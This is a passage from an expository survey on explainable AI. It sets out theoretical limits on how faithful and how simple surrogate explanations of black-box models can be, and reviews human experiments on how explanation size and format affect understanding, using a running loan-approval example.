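Each surrogate in G has a worst error over all inputs, and the distance is the smallest of these worst errors. If G contains the black box itself, the distance is zero.

Suppose applicants can request up to 20,000, and a lender approves every request up to 5,000 and rejects the rest. The black box outputs 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the surrogates are straight lines, and the loss is the absolute difference. No line can be close to 1 at 5,000 and close to 0 just above it, so every line is off by at least 0.5 somewhere near the threshold. The flat line at 0.5 is never off by more than that, so d(f, G) = 0.5.

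Under the no-free-lunch theorem, any surrogate that fits one neighbourhood to within some error ε has a largest error of at least d(f, G) on another neighbourhood of the same input. For an applicant who wants 2,000, the flat line at 1 matches the model exactly for all requests up to 5,000, but it is wrong by 1 for a request of 20,000.

The proof constructs the second neighbourhood in the same way. It takes the "adversarial" input, where the surrogate's error is largest, and defines the neighbourhood as the line segment from x to that input. The largest error on the segment is therefore the surrogate's largest error anywhere. This is at least d(f, G), which is defined as the smallest maximum error that any member of G achieves.

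The theorem is weaker than its name suggests because it concerns only the largest error, and the average error in the second neighbourhood could still be tiny. The adversarial input may also be so far from x that nobody would want the explanation to cover it. For example, an applicant for 2,000 may not care how the model treats a request for 20,000. In practice, nobody can call an explainer the best without saying which inputs its explanation should cover.

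In this example, a tree with a single split at 5,000 matches the lender exactly, so adding such trees to G reduces the distance d(f, G) to zero, and the theorem no longer rules anything out. Adding candidates to G never increases this distance, but it may not reduce it.

### A test with a known answer

Han and colleagues propose a test called model recovery. If the black box f belongs to G, an explainer should return f for some setting of the noise. They recommend choosing an explainer that passes this test for the kind of input in question, then choosing the neighbourhood that suits the application.

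For numerical features and a linear black box, the three explainers that add noise recover the model's weights and the other five don't. Suppose a lender deducts one point per 1,000 requested, and an applicant wants 9,000. The explainers that add noise report −1 per 1,000, the lender's own rate. The others report −9, the total effect of requesting 9,000 rather than nothing. An applicant might well find −9 more useful, but it isn't the model's weight. The −9 figure assumes that "off" means zero. The usual version of LIME for tables uses value ranges instead, with the odd results described earlier.

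Giving the surrogate the changed input itself, and not just the record of what changed, makes the other five pass in the linear case. This small correction doesn't always work for on/off explainers. If the black box's score follows a sine wave that is zero both at the feature's actual value and at zero, switching the feature off never changes the score. An explainer limited to those two values can't detect the wave, however many queries it makes.

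The researchers checked the linear case with a linear regression that predicted life expectancy from 20 features per country and year in World Health Organization data. When explaining 100 cases, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients recovered the model's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input returned the weights multiplied by the inputs. A logistic regression on home-equity credit applications gave the same pattern.

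The researchers then explained a neural network trained on the life-expectancy data and altered the features that each explainer had rated least important. If an explainer is good, altering those features should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, the five on/off and scaling explainers did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. The choice of test therefore largely determines which explainers do best.

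Model recovery is a modest requirement because it tests an explainer on black boxes simple enough to be their own explanation. Passing is little indication of how well the explainer will do on a complicated one.

### When deeper trees are enough

When the black box is more complicated, the designer may want to know how large a surrogate must be. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study this in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) for trees that imitate a black box with yes-or-no outputs. The designer fixes the set of tests a tree may use, and the tree can combine them in any way.

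They call a black box approximable if, for every distribution of inputs and every error ε above zero, some finite tree of any depth disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of the inputs. They call it interpretable if, for small enough ε, the depth needed also has a bound that depends only on ε and not on the distribution.

One might expect many degrees of difficulty, with the necessary depth growing slowly for some black boxes and quickly for others. Bressan and colleagues prove that there are only three cases:

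1. The black box is not approximable.
2. It is approximable, but no formula limits the depth.
3. A single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every ε.

The result requires the set of questions to have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs that the questions can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. If the VC dimension is infinite, the depth in the third case may instead grow with the logarithm of 1/ε.

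A disk illustrates all three cases, though the paper uses a ball in any number of dimensions. The black box outputs "yes" for points inside a circle of radius 1 and "no" for points outside.

Suppose first that the tree can split only on a point's horizontal position. The centre of the disk and a point two units directly above it have the same horizontal position, so every tree gives them the same label, even though one is inside the disk and the other is outside. If half of the inputs are at each point, every tree is wrong half the time, and making it deeper doesn't help. The loan rule based only on age had the same problem.

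Now suppose that each split in the tree can test which side of any straight line a point lies on. With enough lines, the tree can approximate the disk as closely as desired. But the closer the inputs crowd to the circle, the more lines the approximation requires, so no fixed depth is enough for every input distribution.

Finally, suppose that no inputs fall in a narrow ring just outside the circle, called a margin. The tree now needs only a polygon that contains the disk and stays within the ring's outer edge. If the ring is 0.1 wide, a regular octagon fits, so eight questions give perfect agreement for every distribution that leaves the ring empty. A ring 0.01 wide requires a regular polygon with 23 sides. For a lender, a margin would mean that no applicants fall just on the wrong side of the line between approval and refusal.

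#### Why the middle ground is missing

The proof starts from trees that are slightly better than a coin toss, say with an error of 40%. Either some depth d is enough to reach that error on every distribution, or no single depth is enough for all of them.

If no depth is enough, then for any proposed limit there is a distribution on which even getting the error down to 40% requires a deeper tree. Bressan and colleagues mix a sequence of these distributions with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A tree that is accurate enough on the mixture must also do fairly well on each part, so as ε shrinks, the necessary depth repeatedly exceeds the proposed limit.

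If depth d is enough, the minimax theorem from game theory implies that, for any finite set of inputs, some random mixture of depth-d trees gives the right answer for each input at least 60% of the time. A majority vote among a fixed number r of these trees is then right on all the inputs. Attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, and so on, produces a single tree that carries out the vote and has depth at most r × d. Since r doesn't depend on the number of inputs or on ε, neither does the depth. The last step is to choose a finite set of inputs that represents the full distribution well enough.

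#### What a fixed depth is worth

A fixed depth may still be very large. For questions of any kind, the paper gives a depth limit of d/(2γ²) × log(1/(2ε)), where γ is how far the weak trees' error falls below one half. If trees of depth 3 can reach an error of 40%, the limit for an error of 1% is more than 500 levels. Shallower trees may exist, but the theory doesn't guarantee them. Lakkaraju and Caruana considered even a hundred levels too many for a reader.

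The distinction also disappears when the number of possible inputs is finite. For a photo with ten patches, a tree of depth 10 can match any black box on every on/off version, as in LIMEtree. Every black box then falls into the third case, even if no readable tree can imitate it.

The theory still helps decide what to enlarge. In the first case, only new units can help. In the second, a deeper tree may work for current inputs but fail when inputs shift towards the boundary. Bressan and colleagues show that the same three cases arise for many other measures of complexity, including the size of a logical formula, so measuring complexity differently doesn't avoid the problem. Their results cover only global explanations, and only whether a suitable tree exists, not how to find it.

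### What an explanation rules out

A local explanation can be correct and still tell the user nothing about other cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues examine this possibility for tabular data in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (version dated 30 November 2026). They start with the class F of black boxes that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. F is separate from G, the class of surrogates.

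Once the user learns the decision for an input x, only the members of F with the same output at x remain. The explanation then leaves only those for which it would be valid. It is informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it has an above-zero probability of ruling out a combination of outputs that was possible before.

This is a low bar, since ruling out a single combination of outputs in a tiny region is enough. Common explanations still fail it when F is unrestricted:

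| Explanation | Uninformative if the black box may be | Informative if the black box must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on how steep it is | A function with limits on both its steepness and how fast that changes |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision between 0 and 1 | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
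| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |

For gradients, the proof takes any model and any finite list of other applicants. It changes the model in a tiny region around x so that the gradient at x has the required value, without changing the output at x or for anyone on the list. Learning the gradient at x therefore rules out no possible outputs for those applicants. The proof fails if the gradient can change only at a limited rate, because changing it at x then also changes the model's outputs nearby.

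SHAP uses more of the black box's behaviour, so one might expect it to do better. It divides the difference between the output and the average output among the features. With two features, the first gets

½ × (v(1) − v(none)) + ½ × (v(1, 2) − v(2))

where v(1) is the average output when the first feature keeps its value and the second varies, v(none) is the average when both vary, and so on. Apart from the overall average, these quantities depend only on inputs that share at least one exact value with x. If x is a 22-year-old who wants 10,000, they are the inputs with that age or that amount. Other applicants in a random sample will almost never match either number exactly, provided both are measured finely enough. A sufficiently deep tree can give each of them a tiny leaf of their own with any output, then adjust the rest to keep the SHAP values the same.

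A tree with a depth limit of K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. If fitting a varied enough set of outputs uses all of them, the tree cannot be adjusted to produce the required SHAP values as well. The explanation therefore rules out some combinations of outputs.

The argument for anchors is similar. If the model refuses 97% of applicants who meet the rule "25 or under, no job, more than 5,000", any finite list of applicants covered by the rule could still come entirely from the 3% who are not refused. But an anchor with a precision of exactly 1 fixes the decision throughout a region, so it is informative even if the black box is a tree of unlimited depth.

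A counterfactual normally reveals the decision for just one altered applicant. If the search guarantees that this is the closest input with a different decision, the user also learns that every input closer to the original applicant gets the original decision, which is informative for all the classes in the table. Search methods rarely offer this guarantee, but a limit on how fast the black box's score changes can help instead. Suppose positive scores mean approval and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the counterfactual scores 0.4, every input less than 0.2 away from it is also approved.

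The negative results hold for any finite number of explained cases, although for anchors the proof requires that the rules don't overlap.

#### Why a richer surrogate class isn't enough

All of these conditions concern F, the possible black boxes, and a designer can't change F by choosing a more flexible surrogate. Suppose the lender replaces a three-condition rule with a tree of a thousand leaves and reports that the tree agrees with the black box for 99% of applicants. The argument about anchors still applies, because any particular list of applicants could fall in the remaining 1%. By this definition, the tree is therefore as uninformative as the rule.

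That conclusion is too harsh if the user accepts probabilities. For an applicant picked at random, the tree has a 99% chance of giving the right answer. This evidence doesn't count under the definition because it doesn't let the user exclude anything with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave high-probability conclusions to future research, and they say that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging or exploring data.

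For an applicant who plans to change jobs because of an explanation, though, certainty about a specific case matters more than average agreement. A larger G can raise the average, but a guarantee requires either a proof that covers a whole region or a known limit on how complicated the black box is. FAME proves that the features it returns are sufficient, but only for small changes to the input. A lender could provide a known limit by disclosing that its model is, say, a tree of depth 4.

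### Simpler gradients from a smoother network

For image classifiers, a designer can also make the black box itself smoother. The raw gradient of an image network usually looks like noise, so many explainers smooth it, which in effect explains a smoother surrogate instead of the original model. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measure how much fidelity this loses in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*.

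Their complexity measure, expected frequency, is the average spatial frequency in the explanation. It is high when brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels. They define unfaithfulness, the "explanation gap", as the squared difference between the gradients of the network and the surrogate, summed over the data. Because the surrogate is usually implicit, they estimate the gap from how much the explainer changes the expected frequency.

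They trace much of the graininess to ReLU, a common neural network component that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. They trained some networks with ReLU and others with a smooth replacement, (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βx)), which approaches ReLU as β increases. To make the comparison fair, they stopped training at a set accuracy for each dataset. The table shows the results for a small image network, with β = 0.9 for the smooth version and all values multiplied by 10,000.

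| Explainer | Complexity, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Complexity, smooth | Gap, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

With the ReLU network, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM produced simpler pictures but introduced a gap. The smooth network's raw gradient was simpler than either and had no gap. The rate at which fidelity trades off against simplicity therefore depends on the network. Among larger networks pretrained on ImageNet, SmoothGrad's gap was 0.017 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 0.001 for a vision transformer.

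The gap is zero by definition, because a raw gradient involves no surrogate. The estimate can also miss differences, because two pictures can have the same average frequency but highlight different objects. Only someone who can retrain the network can use this solution, so it doesn't help an outsider who has to explain an existing one.

A smooth version of ReLU fits well with the theory of informative explanations. ReLU lets the gradient jump, but the smooth version limits how fast the gradient can change if the network's weights are also bounded. To draw firm conclusions from the gradient, a user would still need to know the limit on its rate of change.

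### Limits from the length of programs

The results so far depend on a particular form of explanation or a particular explainer. Algorithmic information theory gives limits that apply to every form, because it measures the complexity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function. Nobody can compute this length in general, but one can still prove theorems about it.

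Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that if the shortest program for an explanation is shorter than the shortest program for the black box, the two must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and their shortest programs would have the same length.

This applies to rules, trees, formulas and anything else a computer can evaluate. But it guarantees a disagreement on only one input, which might never occur. A large network might also still have a short exact explanation. If a network with a billion weights computes something simple, its shortest program is short too.

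Rao also calculates an explanation size that always suffices when the black box's output changes by at most L per unit of distance and its d features range from 0 to 1. One can divide the input space into small cubes and record a single output for each. With L = 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, two features require 64 cubes, and ten features require about 1.1 trillion. These counts are upper limits, so a particular black box may have a much shorter explanation. Rao states a matching lower limit for every such black box, but it can't be right as stated, because a black box that always gives the same output meets the condition and has a very short exact explanation.

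Local explanations also have an advantage here because, for a given program length, the best local explanation fits its neighbourhood at least as well as the best global one, which could itself be used locally. If the neighbourhood is so small that the output barely changes, a single number is enough. Rao claims that larger neighbourhoods also need only very short explanations, but the proof leaves out the space needed to store the outputs of the different parts.

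Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the picture. They consider models that assign probabilities to possible outputs, such as language models. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute those probabilities as precisely as desired. Apart from smaller terms, they prove that

surprise + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output

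The surprise is log(1/Q), where Q is the probability the model assigns to the correct output, so a good model has a low surprise. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. The inequality holds because the explanation and a code based on the model's probabilities together produce that output, so their combined length can't be less than the complexity.

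If the environment is complex and the model is good, a completely faithful explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that designers should normally give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

How much this constrains an explainer depends on the output. A loan decision is one of two words, and a program that prints one of them is always short, so the inequality doesn't constrain our lender. Because a program can contain the correct output, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than that output. For a detailed image, this can be far more than anyone could read, but for a paragraph of text, it may be only another paragraph. The true minimum length could be much greater than the inequality requires. Suzuki and Wang also don't say how much shorter an explanation could be if it were allowed to be slightly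 unfaithful, which is the question most designers face.

### Would a perfect explanation make the black box unnecessary?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses a similar idea to argue against post-hoc explanation altogether. A completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. An explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are affected has little reason to trust either model.

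Like Müller and colleagues, Rudin points out that even perfect agreement doesn't show that a surrogate uses the black box's logic. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the US data she has studied. A surrogate could therefore imitate such a model quite well with a rule based on race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The same caution applies to the LORE rule that included a defendant's race.

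Rudin's alternative is to train a readable model from the start. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, but she says three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending just as well. At the time, she had never encountered a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

Choosing a readable model sometimes lowers accuracy. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, the black box reached an AUC of 0.917. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) A readable additive model trained on the same task reached 0.900, and predictions rebuilt from the black box's SHAP explanations reached 0.895. They conclude that a black box with explanations performs well, since it keeps the extra accuracy and its explanations convey almost as much about the task as the readable model does. But the people affected receive the black box's decisions rather than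 the rebuilt ones. Rudin could also reply that knowing exactly how each decision was made is worth losing 0.017 in AUC.

Her argument is strongest for a global explanation that is both short and exact, since anyone who had one could discard the black box. It is weaker for local explanations. The rule "25 or under, no job, more than 5,000: denied" could match the model on every applicant it covers, but the lender couldn't rely on it alone because it gives no decision for anyone else. An explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful within its scope without replacing the model.

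*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) goes further and argues that even an inexact explanation can provide understanding. Scientists learn from models that contain strictly false idealisations. A readable model also only simplifies the world, so on this view, accepting one is much like accepting a simplified account of a black box.

The comparison is incomplete because a readable model's rules are the actual reason it rejects an applicant, however badly they describe the world, while a surrogate's rules may not be the reason at all. The paper does require that users remain aware of where and how the explanation departs from the model, but few explainers tell them. Checking whether the surrogate matches the black box on the explained case takes one query. Finding where they start to differ takes many more, and no finite number is enough without a limit on the black box's complexity.

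Sometimes the user doesn't need to know how closely an explanation matches the model. When LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", Ribeiro and colleagues could confirm the problem from the training data, so they only needed the explanation to find out where to look. A rejected applicant usually can't check the training data and has to rely on the explanation itself.

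## How much complexity people can use

Explainers limit the number of features, rules or conditions to help the reader. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, gives the usual reason, that smaller explanations are "generally easier to understand". The review's measures of size include the explanation's file size in bytes, which presumably isn't itself what readers find difficult. It takes experiments with people to find out whether the number of features or rules is.

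### Testing a reader

Suppose a lender gives people a short set of rules that imitates its model. In a forward simulation test, an experimenter describes an applicant and asks what the model will decide. In a verification test, the experimenter states a decision and asks whether it follows from the rules. In a counterfactual test, the experimenter changes one fact about the applicant, such as whether he has a job, and asks whether the decision would change. Simulatability is how well people can predict the model's output with the help of the explanation. Researchers often also time the answers and ask people how much effort they needed or how confident they are.

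Studies differ in whether people can see the explanation during the test. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, hide it, because people could otherwise score perfectly with an explanation that merely gave away the prediction, without learning how the model works. Hiding it makes the test depend more on memory, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) tested people both ways. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that even a good score shows only what someone can predict, which is one part of understanding a model. Human studies are also hard to run on a large scale, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes how some researchers now use language models in place of human readers.

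### Lines, new concepts and repeated terms

Two early studies by largely the same team tried to separate the kinds of complexity that slow readers down: *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen et al., 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen et al., 2019). Participants read rules about which foods an alien likes or which medicines suit it. For example, a rule might recommend dairy or vegetables when it is raining and the alien is grumpy. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens, so they had to rely on the rules, and each question concerned a different alien. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble machine-generated ones.

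They varied the number of lines from 2 to 10 and the number of terms in each recommendation from 2 to 5. They also introduced up to five new concepts, such as "windy" for an alien that is coughing or checking the news. In some questions, the rules named each concept and then used the name, while in others they listed its conditions wherever they applied. They also varied how often the same condition appeared.

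Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people and tested only verification. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 and added simulation and counterfactual questions. Both groups excluded people who failed the practice questions and a few who took far too long, which left 452 participants in the first study and 367 in the second. The table shows the estimated change in seconds per correct answer.

| Change to the explanation | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicine | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicine |
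|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term per recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Concepts written out, not named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more use of each condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Adding a new concept took people more time than adding a new line in all four cases. Repeating conditions added little time, and in 2019 the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. An explainer that penalises repetition as heavily as new concepts therefore probably penalises repetition too heavily.

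The evidence is less clear on whether new concepts slow people more than extra length does. In 2019, five new concepts instead of one added about 24 seconds, while ten lines instead of two added only 8 or 9. In the 2018 medicine questions, the extra lines added more time than the new concepts, about 26 seconds compared with 18. The designs also made concepts more demanding, because participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip most of the extra lines. Some of the added time attributed to concepts may therefore come from extra reasoning steps. Explainers that count lines or conditions don't distinguish text readers can skip from text they must work through.

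Participants were faster when the conditions were written out in the rule itself than when the rule referred to them by name, although both teams had expected names to help. Naming a concept adds a line that readers have to look up, which may explain the delay. The named version would still often score better on a measure that counts conditions, because it states a concept's conditions once instead of repeating them.

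Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect for any of their variations. Narayanan and colleagues found a few, in different directions. In the medicine questions, accuracy fell with the number of lines but rose with the number of new concepts. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder explanations by taking longer. A hurried reader might well make more mistakes with ten lines than with two. The exclusions matter too, because the 2019 study removed 59% of recruits and kept people who had already shown they could do the task.

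Counterfactual questions were much harder to answer than simulation questions. They took 9 to 21 seconds longer, depending on the experiment, and in the experiment on length the odds of a correct answer were roughly four-fifths lower. This is a problem for a refused applicant, who mostly wants to know what would change the decision. An auditor who only checks that decisions follow from the rules has an easier task with the same text. An explainer like LORE supplies counterfactuals directly, so the applicant doesn't have to work them out.

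### Two weights or eight

Weights cause a different difficulty, because a reader has to combine them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and distance from the subway. One version of the model used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and the other used all eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions.

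The researchers built the two versions so that their rounded predictions agreed on every typical apartment in the test. The displayed weights were the model's own, so their fidelity was perfect. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the presentation.

People who saw two weights were the best at predicting the model's output, and those who saw eight were the worst, behind even those who saw none. The eight weights were correct and would have let people calculate the output exactly, but few people are likely to multiply and add eight pairs of numbers for every apartment. Those who saw no weights could still use the ten example predictions that everyone had seen in the training phase.

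Better simulation did not lead to better use of the model. People who saw two weights followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although everyone would have done better on average by copying the model. Visible weights also made one kind of error harder to catch. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights corrected this less than those who didn't.

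Information overload seems to explain the difference between the groups. That difference essentially disappeared in the fourth experiment, when the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual. In the third, participants estimated every price before they first saw the model, and those who could see its weights then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts had in the earlier experiments.

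These results favour two features over eight, but they don't show at what point between the two people start to struggle. In the experiment, using fewer features also didn't reduce fidelity. For most black boxes, however, dropping six of eight features would lower the surrogate's fidelity, and a reader who predicted the surrogate perfectly could still be wrong about the model.

### Grouping and removing detail

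A designer can also simplify an explanation by rewriting it. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) compares two ways to do this, removal and clustering, for programs made of logical rules. Suppose a program decides whether a flower has a scent. If every flower under consideration has spiky leaves, spikiness can't help to tell them apart, so removal omits it from the explanation. If flowers that live in water and flowers that live in mud both count as needing water, clustering lets the explanation say "water or mud" for either.

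Both changes must preserve the program's answer for every case in a chosen set, but removal can mislead people about cases outside it. For example, someone who has never read that a scented flower needs spiky leaves will probably misjudge a scented flower with smooth leaves. A local surrogate can similarly fail outside its neighbourhood.

In an online experiment, just under 100 people learned to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they studied two examples with explanations, then judged six new cases without explanations. Random assignment produced very uneven groups. Nineteen people read full explanations, 19 read clustered explanations, 15 read explanations with details removed, and 44 read explanations that were clustered and had details removed.

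Clustering improved accuracy with or without removal, but removal alone had no significant effect. The overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049). People who read explanations with both changes answered faster than those who read the full or clustered-only versions, which suggests that removal saved time. But Saribatur and colleagues report no significant gain in speed from removal alone, and with 15 people in that group they could easily have missed one.

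If the pattern holds up, it counts against size limits. "Water or mud" is longer than "water", yet the longer wording seems to have helped people more than deleting a condition did, possibly because it tells them how the program treats a case they haven't seen yet. A penalty on length would discourage such wording.

### Heatmaps and the middle of the range

For pictures, explanations often take the form of heatmaps, which colour the regions that most influenced the model. Colin and colleagues measured their usefulness by dividing the accuracy of people who trained with explanations by the accuracy of people who trained without them:

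utility = P(correct prediction of the model's output, with explanations) / P(correct prediction of the model's output, without explanations)

A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The researchers recruited 1,150 people, who each completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. The final score averages utility over the rounds. One group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, to test whether any heatmap would help simply by making people pay more attention.

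The results depended heavily on the task. In a version of the wolf and husky test, where the model relied on the background, Grad-CAM had a utility of 1.34. By the last round, people who had trained with it correctly predicted 84% of the model's outputs, compared with 63% for people without explanations. Two of the other five methods also helped significantly. In a task with two families of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, the best methods reached only 1.13. In the third task, where the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, no method helped, and the best one, Saliency, scored 1.00. The unrelated heatmaps scored below 1 in two of the three tasks, so a misleading explanation may be worse than none.

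Neither fidelity nor simplicity predicted these differences well. Colin and colleagues measured fidelity by deleting the regions each heatmap marked as important, and found that it had at best a weak relation with utility, and possibly a negative one. They measured complexity by how far a standard image format could compress the heatmap. The simplest heatmaps were the most useful in the wolf and husky task, but the leaf results were inconclusive. Each task compared only six methods, so these correlations are rough, and compression may not capture what people find complicated.

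A better predictor was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. A heatmap can show that a model used a fox's ears, but not whether it responded to their width or their shape. A smaller or more faithful heatmap wouldn't show this either. In his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel concludes that heatmaps can be enough to spot a bias in a simple setting but are of little use in complex ones, and he turns to concept-based explanations instead.

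Colin, Fel and their co-authors also argue that the most useful explanations "should lie somewhere in the middle" between complete and easy to understand. This almost has to be true if both extremes are useless, but it leaves open where the middle is. They didn't test the claim by showing people different amounts of the same explanation.

The apartment experiments come closer to such a test, since two weights worked better than none or eight. But those two weights fully described a simple model, so the experiments didn't test partial descriptions of a complicated one. In the fox task, the problem was the kind of information rather than the amount.

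### Explanations for people with a job to do

Many readers want help with a task and don't want to predict what a model will do. An explanation can help them even if they learn little about how the system works.

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to soft-boil virtual eggs in a machine with six settings. A program chose the starting values by Bayesian optimisation, a search method that builds a surrogate from the results so far and uses it to decide what to try next. Some values were slightly wrong, and participants had five attempts to correct them. Each person cooked three eggs without an explanation, then three more with one. The explanation was a bar chart, a set of rules or a few sentences, and it showed which settings to adjust and which to leave alone.

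Participants succeeded with 29% of the eggs without explanations and 54% with explanations. Their average rating of mental demand also fell from 65 to 59 on a scale of 0 to 100, although they had more to read. Success rates were similar across the three formats, with no significant differences.

Everyone cooked without explanations first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, although the researchers varied the eggs to limit this. The finding about format may also apply mainly to short pieces of advice with much the same content. In the earlier test of MUSE, where people had to search through rules for an answer, the layout changed their speed considerably.

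Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gave medical staff increasing amounts of explanation. Their 28 participants, about 60% of them radiologists, examined ultrasound images for breast cancer. They first worked alone, then with the system's diagnosis. In the next three stages, the system added a probability for each possible diagnosis, then marked the suspected tumour, and finally also distinguished areas of high and low confidence. Participants examined ten images at each stage and then rated their mental demand and stress on a five-point scale.

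Mental demand was slightly lower at all three stages with extra information than with the diagnosis alone, but the differences were not significant. Stress rose by 0.39 points when the system marked the tumour. This was the only significant result among six comparisons, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the ratings.

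In Rezaeian and colleagues' results, mental demand was 0.11 points lower at the most detailed stage than with the bare diagnosis, although they say in their discussion that it increased. The study therefore offers little support for the idea that more explanation overloads clinicians, but 28 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

### Applicants, experts and engineers

An applicant refused a loan probably reads the explanation once, without training, and wants to know what to do next. She needs to know the few conditions she could change, and may have no use for an accurate account of how the lender treats everyone else.

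A domain expert already knows many of the concepts that an explanation might mention. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that "cognitive, rather than computational, simplicity" is what matters, and that people differ in which concepts they know and how they understand them. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) also treats understandability as relative to the reader, and proposes measuring it for a particular group before anyone builds the model. A loan officer can read "debt-to-income ratio" as a single item, but an applicant may first need a definition. A new concept of this kind slowed Lage's participants by about six seconds.

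Experts also differ from one another. In the breast cancer study, older participants reported less mental demand and stress than younger ones. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that experience made the work easier, though splitting 28 people by age leaves very small groups.

An engineer looking for faults can spend an hour on an explanation that would be useless in a refusal letter. But time and expertise may not solve the problem in the apartment experiments, where seeing the model's weights distracted people from an obviously strange case. An engineer may need a warning about unusual inputs more than a shorter list of weights.

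The right amount of detail can also depend on what might go wrong. Lage and colleagues cite a study of a recommendation system in which people needed complete explanations to understand accurately how it worked. They also cite a clinical study in which very detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the system too much, while short explanations or none reduced both trust and overreliance.

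Much of this reasoning about audiences is inference. Lage, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Colin all recruited paid online workers, and none of them tested the same explanation on applicants, experts and engineers. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores expertise, though the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

### Seven items

Designers sometimes cite working memory to justify limiting the size of an explanation. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, which might suggest a limit of seven features for everyone.

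An item in Miller's sense can be large, however. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are nine items to someone who reads them one by one but three to someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. The number of items therefore depends on what the reader already knows. This may also explain why named concepts slowed people down in the alien experiments. Unlike "FBI", a name such as "windy" for a coughing alien was new to participants, so they had to learn it first.

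The memory limit applies only to what people must hold in mind. Lage's participants could see the rules and skip to the relevant line, so they didn't have to remember ten lines at once. Someone who calculates a price from eight weights can look at the weights but still has to remember a running total. In the flower experiment, people had to remember the explanations, so it makes more sense that clustering helped there.

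*CoAX* (2026), which simulates readers with a cognitive model, also suggests that the number of features is too crude a measure of complexity. Changing how many features the simulated readers attended to had no consistent effect on their accuracy, while more forgetting made them less accurate. This result does not support a fixed number of features, although a simulation can only suggest what to test on people.

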